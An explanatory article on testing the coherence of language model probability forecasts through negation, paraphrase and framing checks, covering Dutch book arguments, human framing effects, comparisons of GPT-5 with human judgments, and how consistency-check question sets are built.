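# Framing and negation tests of language model forecasts

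## What a coherent forecast is

Framing and negation tests let researchers examine a language model's probability forecasts without waiting to see how events turn out. A researcher asks the model how likely an event is, then asks again in different words, or asks how likely the event is not to happen, and compares the numbers.

A model that gives a probability of 0.5 to "the bill will pass this year" and 0.6 to "the bill will not pass this year" is incoherent. Exactly one of the two must happen, so the probabilities should sum to 1, but these sum to 1.1. A 60% chance that the bill fails implies a 40% chance that it passes, so the model has in effect given the same event both 0.5 and 0.4. Either answer could be sensible by itself, and the pair doesn't show which one is wrong or whether both are.

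In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used this pair to set the threshold for failing a check. The pair scores about 0.01 on their measure of incoherence, and a model fails a check if it scores that much or more. They compare the error to giving the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning an American presidential election.

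### Terms

A *forecasting question* is a yes/no question about a future event, with written criteria and a date by which somebody settles it. One example, from the forecasting website Metaculus, is whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030. In the version that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, at least one person must be alive on landing and go outside onto the surface, SpaceX must confirm the landing, and a space agency such as NASA settles any dispute. The *resolution* is the answer recorded once people know the outcome. If nobody has landed by the deadline, the question resolves No. The wording of the criteria can change the answer. Here the title has "before 2030" but the criteria allow a landing up to 31 December 2030, so a landing in June 2030 would be a No by the title and a Yes by the criteria.

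The *complement* of an event is the event that occurs exactly when the original does not. For the Mars question, the complement covers every way of missing the criteria, including a failed SpaceX landing, no attempt at all, or a crew that lands safely but never leaves the ship. A Republican victory and a Democratic victory are not complements, because an independent could win, so their probabilities can sum to less than 1 but never to more. The probabilities of an event and its complement must sum to exactly 1, so a sum of 0.9 is an error, just as 1.1 is.

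A set of stated probabilities is *coherent* if it fits at least one probability distribution, meaning that some way of dividing a total probability of 1 among the possible outcomes reproduces every stated number. For the bill, 0.45 and 0.55 are coherent, but 0.5 and 0.6 are not because they add up to 1.1.

*Description invariance* means giving an event the same probability however one describes it. "The bill will pass before 1 July" and "the bill will pass by the end of 30 June" should get the same probability, and a forecaster who gives them different ones shows a *framing effect*. Description invariance is part of coherence, provided the two sentences describe the same event, because a probability distribution assigns each event only one probability.

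The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample at the time.

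*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a probability of 0.7, about seventy of them should happen.

### The Dutch book

The classic argument for coherence comes from betting. Bruno de Finetti treated a probability as a price. A forecaster who gives an event 0.5 should be willing to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets at the forecaster's stated probabilities that makes the forecaster lose whatever happens. In works of 1937 and 1974, de Finetti set out the theorem that, for any finite collection of events, the stated probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) build their test on this theorem in *Dutch Books for Language Models*.

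If a forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to the two sides of a question, a bettor can easily make a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. The bettor sells the forecaster one ticket on each side at the forecaster's own prices.

| Forecaster's gain or loss | The bill passes | The bill does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| $1 ticket on "will pass", bought for $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
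| $1 ticket on "will not pass", bought for $0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The forecaster has paid $1.10 for two tickets, and exactly one of them will pay a dollar. If the stated probabilities had been 0.5 and 0.4, the bettor would have bought both tickets from the forecaster for 90 cents and collected the dollar. In either case, the bettor makes 10 cents without needing an opinion about the bill.

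Coherent prices fit some probability distribution. Under that distribution, each ticket costs exactly what it pays on average, so any combination of bets breaks even on average and cannot win in every possible outcome. The converse, that incoherent prices always let a bettor guarantee a profit, is harder to show, but a graph illustrates the idea. When the prices for an event and its complement are plotted as a point, the coherent pairs all lie on the line where the prices sum to 1. The point for 0.5 and 0.6 lies off that line, and the shortest way back to it lowers both prices equally. This direction corresponds to the bettor's strategy of selling equal amounts of both tickets.

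The theorem covers more than pairs. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and a model gives each a 0.4 chance of winning and a 0.6 chance of losing. Each pair of forecasts passes the negation check because it sums to 1, but the forecasts are still incoherent because the three chances of winning sum to 1.2. A bettor who sells the model a ticket on each candidate at these odds, with the winning ticket paying $1, takes in $1.20 and pays out $1. Checking each event only against its complement can therefore miss incoherence across a larger set of events.

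A language model is not betting and has no money to lose, as Andrews and Sarkar accept. Nobody can trade against the forecasts they collected, and they use the "profit" only to measure how incoherent the forecasts are. They also treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to anything one would want to call its beliefs. The test does not require settling whether they do. The betting must be limited in some way, because a bettor facing fixed prices could repeat the same winning trade forever. Measures of incoherence differ mainly in how they set this limit.

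### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster can pass these checks and still be bad at forecasting. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who answers 50% to every question. Its probabilities for an event and its complement sum to 1, and it gives the same number for two wordings of one event, even though it knows nothing about the events. They name three of their ten checks that this forecaster would pass, and working through the rest shows that it passes seven of the ten. It fails only the checks that require probabilities to multiply or to add up across mutually exclusive outcomes. In a race with three candidates, for example, it gives each a 50% chance of winning, for a total of 150%.

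Calibration may not expose a forecaster that always answers 50% either. If a researcher includes the negation of every question in the test, one question in each pair resolves Yes and the other resolves No. Exactly half of the answers are then Yes, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The researcher can still detect the problem from the forecaster's Brier score of 0.25.

Andrews and Sarkar describe a more extreme case, a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster assigns probability 1 to every event that such a rise implies and 0 to every event it rules out. These probabilities fit a distribution that puts all its weight on a single outcome, so no Dutch book is possible. The forecasts are still hopeless, and on a yes/no question where the forecaster is certain and wrong, the Brier score is 1, the worst possible.

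An incoherent forecaster can also do better than a coherent one. If the bill fails, the pair 0.5 and 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.205, which beats the 0.25 of somebody who says 50% to both questions. But some other coherent pair will always beat it. Compare it with 0.45 and 0.55:

| Brier score over the two questions | The bill passes | The bill does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.3050 | 0.2050 |
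| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.3025 | 0.2025 |

The coherent pair's Brier score is 0.0025 lower in both columns. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower Brier score however things turn out. So incoherence does make forecasts less accurate, but here the loss is tiny compared with the improvement that would come from knowing something about the bill. Studies so far suggest that more coherent models also tend to be more accurate.

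### Testing without outcomes

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's running comparison of human and machine forecasts, though the human forecasts date from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a round of a Metaculus contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance. People took the top four individual places.

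Language models are not generally coherent. Andrews and Sarkar found incoherence across families of models when they put questions to them one at a time, which is roughly how ordinary users would ask. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* in August that forecasting agents "now understand probabilities add to 100%", which may be true of the purpose-built agents he had in mind.

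Language models now forecast about as well as the best people, so researchers can no longer count on a better human forecaster to grade their forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal test as collecting forecasts on open questions and scoring them as the questions resolve. That can take months or years. The Mars question may not resolve until the end of 2030, when the model that gave the forecast will probably be out of use.

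So researchers usually *backtest*: they ask a model about events that have already resolved, and try to hold it to what people knew at some earlier date. *Pitfalls* gives examples of several ways that answers leak into such tests. One is through the choice of questions. Suppose that in 2021 somebody asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a tester in 2025 can use that question only because she has died. A forecaster who knows the date of the test can work out the answer from the question's inclusion. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had this kind of flaw, and at least 10% in another.

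Search engines can also leak answers. A search for a Nobel Peace Prize winner, restricted to January to September 2024, returned a page dated January that mentioned the prize, although the committee did not announce it until October. Testers also can't rely on a model's training cutoff, the date after which its developers say it has no knowledge. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when told in a prompt that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. *Pitfalls* concedes that this evidence is limited, because the press was already discussing a visit in October and the model could have guessed.

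A common check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, and to suspect leakage if it does better on the older ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this does not work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff. Even partial leakage can greatly improve a score. If leaked information moves a forecast halfway to the true answer, the squared error falls to a quarter, so the model gets 75% of the benefit of having memorised the outcome. Zhang and Stadie do not reject backtests, but argue that a backtest needs a trustworthy reference, such as a second model that cannot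 have seen the answers. Some questions, however, have no useful past to test on. *Consistency Checks* points out that before 2020 a researcher would have struggled to find suitable past questions about pandemics.

Researchers can test a model's coherence without knowing the outcomes, because they only need to know how the questions relate to each other. The test therefore works as well for an event in 2028 as for one next week. Leaked answers can still make a model look better, though. A model that had memorised every outcome would answer 1 or 0 each time, and Andrews and Sarkar note that their measure would then show no incoherence.

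## How wording shifts human probability judgments, and whether models shift the same way

Psychologists were checking people's probability judgments against one another long before language models existed. They found that the probability people give an event depends on how it is worded, and shifts in fairly regular ways. Language models learned from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up the same patterns. The models researchers have tested show some of these patterns and reverse others.

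### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and only indirectly to the events. Each description has a *support*, a number for how strong the evidence for it seems. When a person judges how likely A is rather than B, and exactly one of them must hold, the answer is A's share of the total support:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

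*Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) gives the example of an election in which the Democrat is also the incumbent. "The Democratic candidate wins" and "the incumbent candidate wins" describe the same outcome, but they can bring different evidence to mind and so have different support. A person who follows the formula will then give them different probabilities, which is a framing effect.

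The formula also implies that people should pass the simplest negation check, because swapping A and B gives s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)), and the two fractions add up to 1 whatever the supports are.

When people judge three or more options separately, their probabilities sum to more than 1. A *partition* is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, such as each of five nominated films winning an Oscar. Someone judging film A's chances weighs it against "not A", which lumps the other four films together. According to the theory, those four then get less support than they would separately, because the person overlooks some of the evidence for them. Suppose each film has a support of 1, but "not A" has a support of 3 instead of 4. Film A then gets a probability of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, instead of 0.2. The same happens when the person judges each of the other films, so the five probabilities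 sum to 1.25.

Koehler, Brenner and Tversky suggested in 1997 that people consider an option's rivals less carefully when the option itself has strong support. In the Oscar example, suppose the support for every film doubles to 2 and people count only half of the rivals' support instead of three quarters. Each film then gets a probability of 2/(2 + 4), or a third, and the sum rises to 1.67, although no film has gained on any other. When Koehler and colleagues gave people a murder story with five suspects, the probabilities of guilt summed to more if the story contained stronger evidence against every suspect.

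Listing the parts of an event is called *unpacking*. Brenner and Koehler use a man called Joe who may fly to Miami this year, for business or for pleasure. Write A for "Joe will fly to Miami" and A₁ and A₂ for the two kinds of trip. The theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Under the first inequality, adding the words "for business or pleasure" to a question about a flight should raise the probability people give, or at least not lower it, because the words remind them of reasons to fly. The second inequality, an assumption Rottenstreich and Tversky added in 1997, covers separate questions. The probabilities people give for a business trip and for a holiday should add up to at least the probability they give in answer to one question that mentions both.

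Tversky and Koehler's best-known experiment was about causes of death in the United States. One group put the probability that a death was from natural causes at 58% on average. Another group judged the parts separately and gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes. These add up to 73%, although the three parts together are the same event the first group judged. The 15-point difference combines the two effects in the formula, since it compares an unlisted whole with separately judged parts. Tversky and Koehler also found that the sum of the parts exceeded the whole by less when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities.

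The finding that people's probabilities for an event and its complement sum to about 1 may not mean that their feelings of certainty are complementary too. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* discusses a raffle experiment by Windschitl and Wells (1998). A person holds 22 tickets and other people hold 56, so the chance of winning is 28%. In one version a single rival holds many of the 56, and in the other they are spread about evenly among several people. How certain people felt of winning and what they decided differed between the versions, but the numerical probabilities they gave hardly changed. People seem to fall back on rules they know when they have to give a number. The training data of a language model certainly includes the rule that the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1, so a model's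 forecasts could sum to 1 for the same reason.

### Lists and leftovers

Anyone who writes a question with several options has to decide which to name and which to leave under "other". Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed in 1978 how much this choice matters. They gave people a *fault tree*, a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, and asked what share of failures belonged to each branch. The full tree had six named branches, such as battery and ignition faults, and a seventh for all other problems. People assigned about 8% of failures to the seventh.

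Another group got a tree with three of the named branches missing. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have risen to about 47%, based on the first group's answers. The group gave it 14%. Car mechanics also overlooked the missing branches. When the researchers split one branch into two, people gave the pair a larger combined share than the single branch.

Fox and Clemen (2005) call this kind of effect *partition dependence*. In their explanation, people start by giving every listed option an equal share, then adjust towards what they know, but not far enough. Suppose someone's evidence points to a 10% chance of a recession, but they move only halfway there from the equal share. If the options are "recession" and "no recession", they start at 50% and end at 30%. If the questioner divides "no recession" into slow, moderate and fast growth, they start at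 25% and end at 17.5%. The probabilities sum to 1 in both lists, so the error shows only in a comparison between them.

People with practical experience make these mistakes too. In one experiment, 32 men who had planned searches for lost people judged how likely it was that a missing person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways he could have left thought it more likely that he had. Mandel (2005) found a similar effect in forecasts of terrorism, where spelling out kinds of attack raised the probability people gave to an attack.

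Unpacking an event can also lower its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, varied which examples the question mentioned. Naming typical examples, as in "heart disease, cancer, stroke or any other disease", left the judged probability about the same as for plain "disease". Naming unusual ones, as in "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease", lowered it. They concluded that support theory, as it stood, could not explain this. A tester who lists the parts of an event therefore can't assume which way the answers will move.

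### Conjunctions

Adding a detail to a prediction cannot make it more likely to come true, but people often judge the more detailed prediction more probable. This error is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second answer cannot be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

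Some critics suspect that readers take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, cite later experiments that tried to rule out such misreadings and still found the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested professional forecasters, at a congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second event is a special case of the first, but its average estimate was 0.47%, against 0.14% for the first. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations that they hadn't thought of. An error of a third of a percentage point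 would barely change a Brier score, but a threefold difference matters much more to someone who sets insurance prices by such forecasts.

### Gain and loss wording

Psychologists often use "framing effect" for a change in people's decisions instead. *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by Sher and McKenzie, defines it as two equivalent descriptions of a problem leading people to choose differently. The standard example is the *Asian disease problem*, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts, and there are two programmes to choose from.

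| Wording | First programme | Second programme | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 200 people are saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | First (72%) |
| Losses | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | Second (78%) |

The rows describe the same two programmes. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* also gives a medical example, in which people favour a treatment more when they read how many patients survive five years than when they read how many die.

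The problem states the chances, and they are the same in both versions, so none of these people has misjudged a probability. The wording changes how much they are willing to gamble. A model's advice could therefore change between gain and loss wording even if its forecasts were perfectly coherent.

In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie question whether people are irrational when their judgments shift with wording. Two logically equivalent sentences can carry different information, because a listener can learn something from the speaker's choice between them. For example, people tend to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears the phrase has some evidence that the glass was full earlier. Sher and McKenzie call two wordings *information equivalent* only if the choice between them gives the listener no relevant information.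 They argue that only a shift in judgment between information-equivalent wordings would count against someone's rationality.

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about ground beef, which shoppers like better when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". Perhaps "lean" just sounds nicer, but the label may also suggest that the meat is leaner than most, which would make the preference sensible. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) describe how this argument applies to a gamble presented as having either a "90% chance of winning" or a "10% chance of losing".

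The wording of a forecasting question can also carry information. "Will the minister still be in office on 1 June?" suggests that somebody doubts it, and "Will the minister leave office before 1 June?" suggests this more strongly. A forecaster who sees only one of these questions could reasonably take the hint into account. Two forecasters, or one model in two separate conversations, could then give inconsistent probabilities even though each answer made good use of the information available. This doesn't justify inconsistent answers from someone who sees both questions together. It is also a weak justification when the two wordings differ only in the word "not" and come with the same long list of criteria, because the wording then reveals little extra.

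### What noise can explain

Costello and Watts (2014) offered a simpler explanation for many of these errors, in which people follow probability theory but with some random noise. In their model, a person judges an event by recalling past cases and counting those in which it happened, and misreads each case with a small probability d. If the event happened in a fraction p of the cases, the person counts p(1 − d) of them correctly and adds (1 − p)d by mistake. The average judgment is therefore

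(1 − 2d)p + d

With the noise parameter d at 0.1, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82 on average, and 0.1 becomes 0.18, because the noise pulls judgments towards 0.5. For an event and its complement, the two pulls cancel and the sum stays at 1. With three or more outcomes, the sum exceeds 1 because most of the outcomes are unlikely and get pulled up. The sum over n outcomes is 1 + (n − 2)d.

| Quantity | Value under probability theory | Average judgment when d = 0.1 |
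|---|---|---|
| An event plus its complement | 1 | 1 |
| Three outcomes of a partition | 1 | 1.1 |
| Five outcomes of a partition | 1 | 1.3 |
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |

The formula makes the same two predictions as support theory, without assuming that people forget rival possibilities. It can also fit the judgments about causes of death. The estimates for three parts judged separately should add up to 2d more than the estimate for the whole, so the 15-point gap would need a d of 7.5%.

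The *Bayesian sampler* of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) gives nearly the same predictions. In this model, people recall cases correctly but recall only a few. They know that a few cases are weak evidence, so they mix in a mild prior expectation that favours neither answer. Someone who recalls eight cases and adds one imaginary case on each side gives an average estimate of 0.8p + 0.1, the same as in Costello and Watts's model when d is 0.1.

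Costello and Watts can explain a conjunction fallacy in average answers only by also assuming that people make more mistakes with complicated events. Suppose B has a true probability of 0.1 and "A and B" has 0.09. If the error rate d is 0.1 for B and 0.15 for "A and B", the average answers are 0.18 for B and 0.213 for "A and B", so people on average judge the conjunction more likely than B alone. In the Bayesian sampler, people draw fewer cases for a conjunction, which has the same effect.

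Noise is a weaker explanation for the experiments that change only the wording. Noise alone doesn't explain why people would judge "disease" more probable than a list of unusual diseases ending in "any other disease", since both describe the same event. If a longer question adds noise, the extra noise should lower estimates for likely events and raise them for unlikely ones, whichever examples the question names.

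The probabilities people give to an event and its complement can also sum to 1 on average even when individuals make large errors. If one person's answers sum to 1.2 and another's to 0.8, the average is 1, but both people are incoherent. To keep such errors from cancelling out, researchers use the *negation gap*, the absolute difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. Both people in this example have a gap of 0.2.

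### The same tasks for models

Early language models made the same mistakes as people. GPT-3 got the Linda problem wrong, as Jhang (2026) notes in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested models on combinations of probabilities that must equal a fixed value, like the one in the last row of the table above. The models' answers deviated from those values in systematic ways that resembled people's. When asked about the same event repeatedly, a model also varied most in its answers for events of middling probability, as people do. Zhu and Griffiths suggested that language models could be doing something like the Bayesian sampler. Jhang adds that larger models were less incoherent in those tests. All of these models are now several generations old.

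Imannezhad and colleagues made a much closer comparison. Their human data came from Huang and colleagues, who had questioned 1,451 Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person gave 78 probabilities about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win certain states. The questions covered single states, pairs ("Biden wins Ohio and Missouri"), alternatives joined by "or", and one result given another. Imannezhad and colleagues created personas matching 553 of these people in age, gender, education and home state. They then had GPT-5 adopt each persona and answer the same questions, under the same instructions to go by first impressions and treat the result as unknown.

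| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap from 1 for "Trump wins" plus "Biden wins" in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average gap from 1 for the four possible results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "And" judgments higher than at least one part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those that were higher than both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "Or" judgments lower than at least one part | 57.5% | 18.7% |

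The first row treats a Trump win and a Biden win as complements, which is close enough for an American state. GPT-5's figure there is only six or seven percentage points in total across 1,659 pairs of answers. People's answers missed a sum of 1 by about 25 points on a typical pair, even though they gave both answers in the same block of questions. The noise models predict a sum of 1 only on average, so they allow gaps on single pairs. Support theory's formula makes every pair sum to exactly 1, so it fits these answers only with a good deal of added random error.

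In the second row, people's figure of 1.25 is the gap between the sum of their four probabilities and 1. That sum can't be less than 0, so a gap above 1 can only come from a sum above 2. Answering 50% to everything would give a gap of exactly 1, so people did worse than that. This is an extreme form of the overcounting that support theory predicts for a partition.

GPT-5's probabilities for complementary outcomes summed to about 100% even though it did not keep its answers near 50%. It put Trump 82 points ahead of Biden in Missouri and 39 points behind in Michigan. Memory of the result does not seem to explain the sums either, since GPT-5 had Trump ahead in Georgia, which Biden won. When Imannezhad and colleagues moved the questions to the 2028 election, with unnamed candidates and 100 of the personas, GPT-5's conjunction error rate fell to 12.9%, and its answers on complements were as good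 as before.

The order of the questions may explain more. GPT-5 always had its seven most recent answers in its context, and the six questions about single states came first. When it judged Trump's chances in Ohio after Biden's, it could therefore subtract its figure for Biden from 100. The longer questions came afterwards, and by the eighth of them, all six single-state answers had dropped out of the context. GPT-5's errors appeared when it had to compare "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri" with a number that was no longer there. Imannezhad and colleagues expected the number of answers kept in context to make little difference, but they didn't test any other number. Their result shows that GPT-5 gives consistent probabilities for complements when its earlier answers are in context, but not whether it would do so if each question came in a fresh conversation.

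GPT-5 also differed from people in that its "and" and "or" errors were strongly correlated. The correlation was 0.97 across the GPT-5 personas and 0.03 among people. Imannezhad and colleagues connect this to an early model of judgment based on the mathematics of quantum theory, in which thinking about one event changes how a person sees the next. That model links the two kinds of error, and it allows a conjunction to be judged more likely than one of its parts but never more likely than both. The researchers concede that the correlation could also be a by-product of GPT-5's low error rates.

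If a model's probabilities for complementary statements add up to 1, that would be enough to produce the link between "and" errors and "or" errors. Suppose a model gives 0.62 to "Biden wins both Ohio and Missouri" and 0.60 to "Biden wins Ohio", which is a small conjunction fallacy. If its other answers are complementary, it gives 0.38 to "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" and 0.40 to "Trump wins Ohio". The "or" statement is then 0.02 less probable than one of its parts. Each "and" error would bring an "or" error, and GPT-5 made the two at almost identical rates. People's probabilities for complementary statements don't reliably add up to 1, so people can make one error without the other.

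### Three options, and two ways of describing two

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested the predictions of support theory more directly on two other systems: Jev, a commercial system from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. The questions were about texts, not future events. In 100 of the 160 items, for example, a second sentence could follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. Li and colleagues asked about each possibility separately, and for Jev they sent each question as a new request.

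Jev's three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Its probabilities for a label and for "not" that label summed to 1.05, so the sum over three options was further above 1 than the sum over two, as it is for people. Qwen3.8-27B erred in the opposite direction, with its three probabilities summing to only 0.71. Li and colleagues measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes" rather than "no". A different *readout*, or way of taking a probability from a model, might have given a different sum, and they did not ask the model to write out numbers for all the question types.

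Neither system showed the unpacking effect. With three labels X, Y and Z, "either Y or Z" and "not X" describe the same event, and support theory predicts that people will give a higher probability to the wording that lists the parts. Jev gave the list a probability 0.05 lower on average, and Qwen3.8-27B gave it one 0.06 lower. The human effect may have been missing because Y and Z were the only alternatives to X and the question had already defined them, so listing them added no new possibilities. That doesn't explain why both systems gave the list a lower probability.

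Jev's numbers look more like the pull towards 0.5 in the noise models. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so a coherent system's answers must average 1/3 for single labels and 2/3 for pairs of labels. Jev's answers were 0.047 too high on single labels and 0.043 too low on "either Y or Z". These errors are almost equal and opposite, as they would be under the formula (1 − 2d)p + d with d at about 0.14. But random variation can't be the cause, since Jev's answers to repeated requests differed by only 0.012 on average. Jev also treated "not X" differently from "either Y or Z". Its answers to "not X" were 0.007 too high, whereas the formula would make them too low.

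### Words for probabilities, and spread

People and models also assign different numbers to probability words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on words such as "likely", and compared the answers with a summary of 20 studies of people. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact complements, their numbers would sum to 100. People's sum fell 15 points short and the models' about 4. For "probable" and "improbable", the shortfalls were 16 and 9. The models' sums were closer to 100 because they gave both words in each pair higher numbers than people did. For "possible", the models' average was 51 and people's was 37. A forecaster who translates words into numbers can therefore fail a negation check just because the numbers for opposite words don't sum to 100. A person who reads "unlikely" in a model's forecast will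 also tend to assume a lower probability than the model would give as a number.

People and models may differ most in how much their answers vary. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, collected judgments on 210 everyday inferences, such as whether the crops died, given that there was a drought. Between 25 and 30 people rated each inference from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, each rated it 30 times. People used the whole scale and disagreed most about the inferences in the middle. The models seldom gave middling ratings, and their repeated answers almost never varied as much as the answers of different people. Some of this difference in variation is to be expected, because repeated runs of one model don't differ in life experience as people do.

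The noise models explain human incoherence by random errors and a pull towards 50%. The language models that Kamath and colleagues tested showed little random error and avoided probabilities near 50%. In a follow-up, Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost exactly the same number each time it was asked the same question. If a model like that gives an event and its complement probabilities that sum to 1.1, the excess is not due to random variation, and asking again will not remove it.

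## How related questions are built and put to a model

A coherence test needs sets of questions whose logical relations are certain. Researchers can write a few by hand, but they have to automate the work if they want thousands, and a model asked to negate a question sometimes writes something that isn't quite its negation. The results also depend on how the questions are presented, since the same model can look badly incoherent when each question is asked in a new conversation but almost perfectly coherent when it sees them all together.

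The approach goes back to Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, who argued in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) that people can check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other even when they can't tell whether the answers are right. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 one-sentence forecasting questions, and both models failed even simple checks such as negation. Paleka and colleagues then built an automated pipeline for forecasting questions with written resolution criteria.

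### Base questions

The pipeline starts from ordinary forecasting questions, called base questions. Some came from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Paleka and colleagues kept only questions that were due to resolve, and did resolve, between 1 May and 15 August 2024, after the training cutoff of every model they tested. That left more than 500 questions. GPT-4o then checked whether each question's title matched its criteria, whether the criteria were clear and whether the question was about real events. 242 questions passed.

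A second set came from news articles.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles collected from July and August 2024 | 1,019 |
| Articles suitable for writing questions | 744 |
| Draft questions | 832 |
| Questions left after checking and rewriting | 221 |
| Questions after swapping in similar companies, places or people | 4,763 |
| Questions with a confirmed outcome | 2,621 |
| Questions used to compare coherence with accuracy | 1,000 |

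Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so a question based on an article will usually resolve Yes. To correct this bias, Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write variants with details swapped. For example, a question about Tesla upgrading the software in 1.5 million vehicles in China became one about Ford doing so in the United States. A model with internet access looked up the outcomes, and its error rate was below 5% when they tested it on the questions from forecasting websites. A coherence test doesn't need these outcomes, but they collected them to see whether coherent forecasters are also accurate.

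Questions generated from news articles could also have contradictory answers. For example, one article reported that Joe Biden was staying in the presidential race, and a later one reported that he had withdrawn. Paleka and colleagues therefore deleted the older article whenever two were very similar. They also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet phrased questions better than GPT-4o but sometimes invented details that were not in the article, so they added a step to catch these.

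For the third set, GPT-4o wrote questions from a list of topics, using a few existing questions as style examples. This produced 900 verified questions that resolve in or before 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 1 January 2028. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from these questions. No answers exist yet, so a model trained on the questions would not have learned any outcomes from them.

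Long-range questions do become outdated, however. One published example is about the revenues of the space industry, first given that the Democrats win a majority in the House of Representatives in the 2026 elections and then given that they don't. Those elections took place in November 2026, so one of the two conditions is now false. For a model with current information, this is no longer the kind of question the researchers wrote.

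### From one question to a set

GPT-4o next writes the related questions. There are ten kinds of check, and in the table A, B and C stand for events.

| Check | Questions | Rule for the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; A in other words | The two are equal |
| Consequence | A; B, where A implies B | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| And | A; B; A and B | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
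| Or | A; B; A or B | P(A or B) is no lower than P(A) or P(B), and no higher than their sum |
| And with or | A; B; A and B; A or B | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| But | A; B but not A; A or B | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | A; B given A; A and B | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Chained conditional | A; B given A; C given A and B; all three | The first three multiply to give the fourth |
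| Expected evidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

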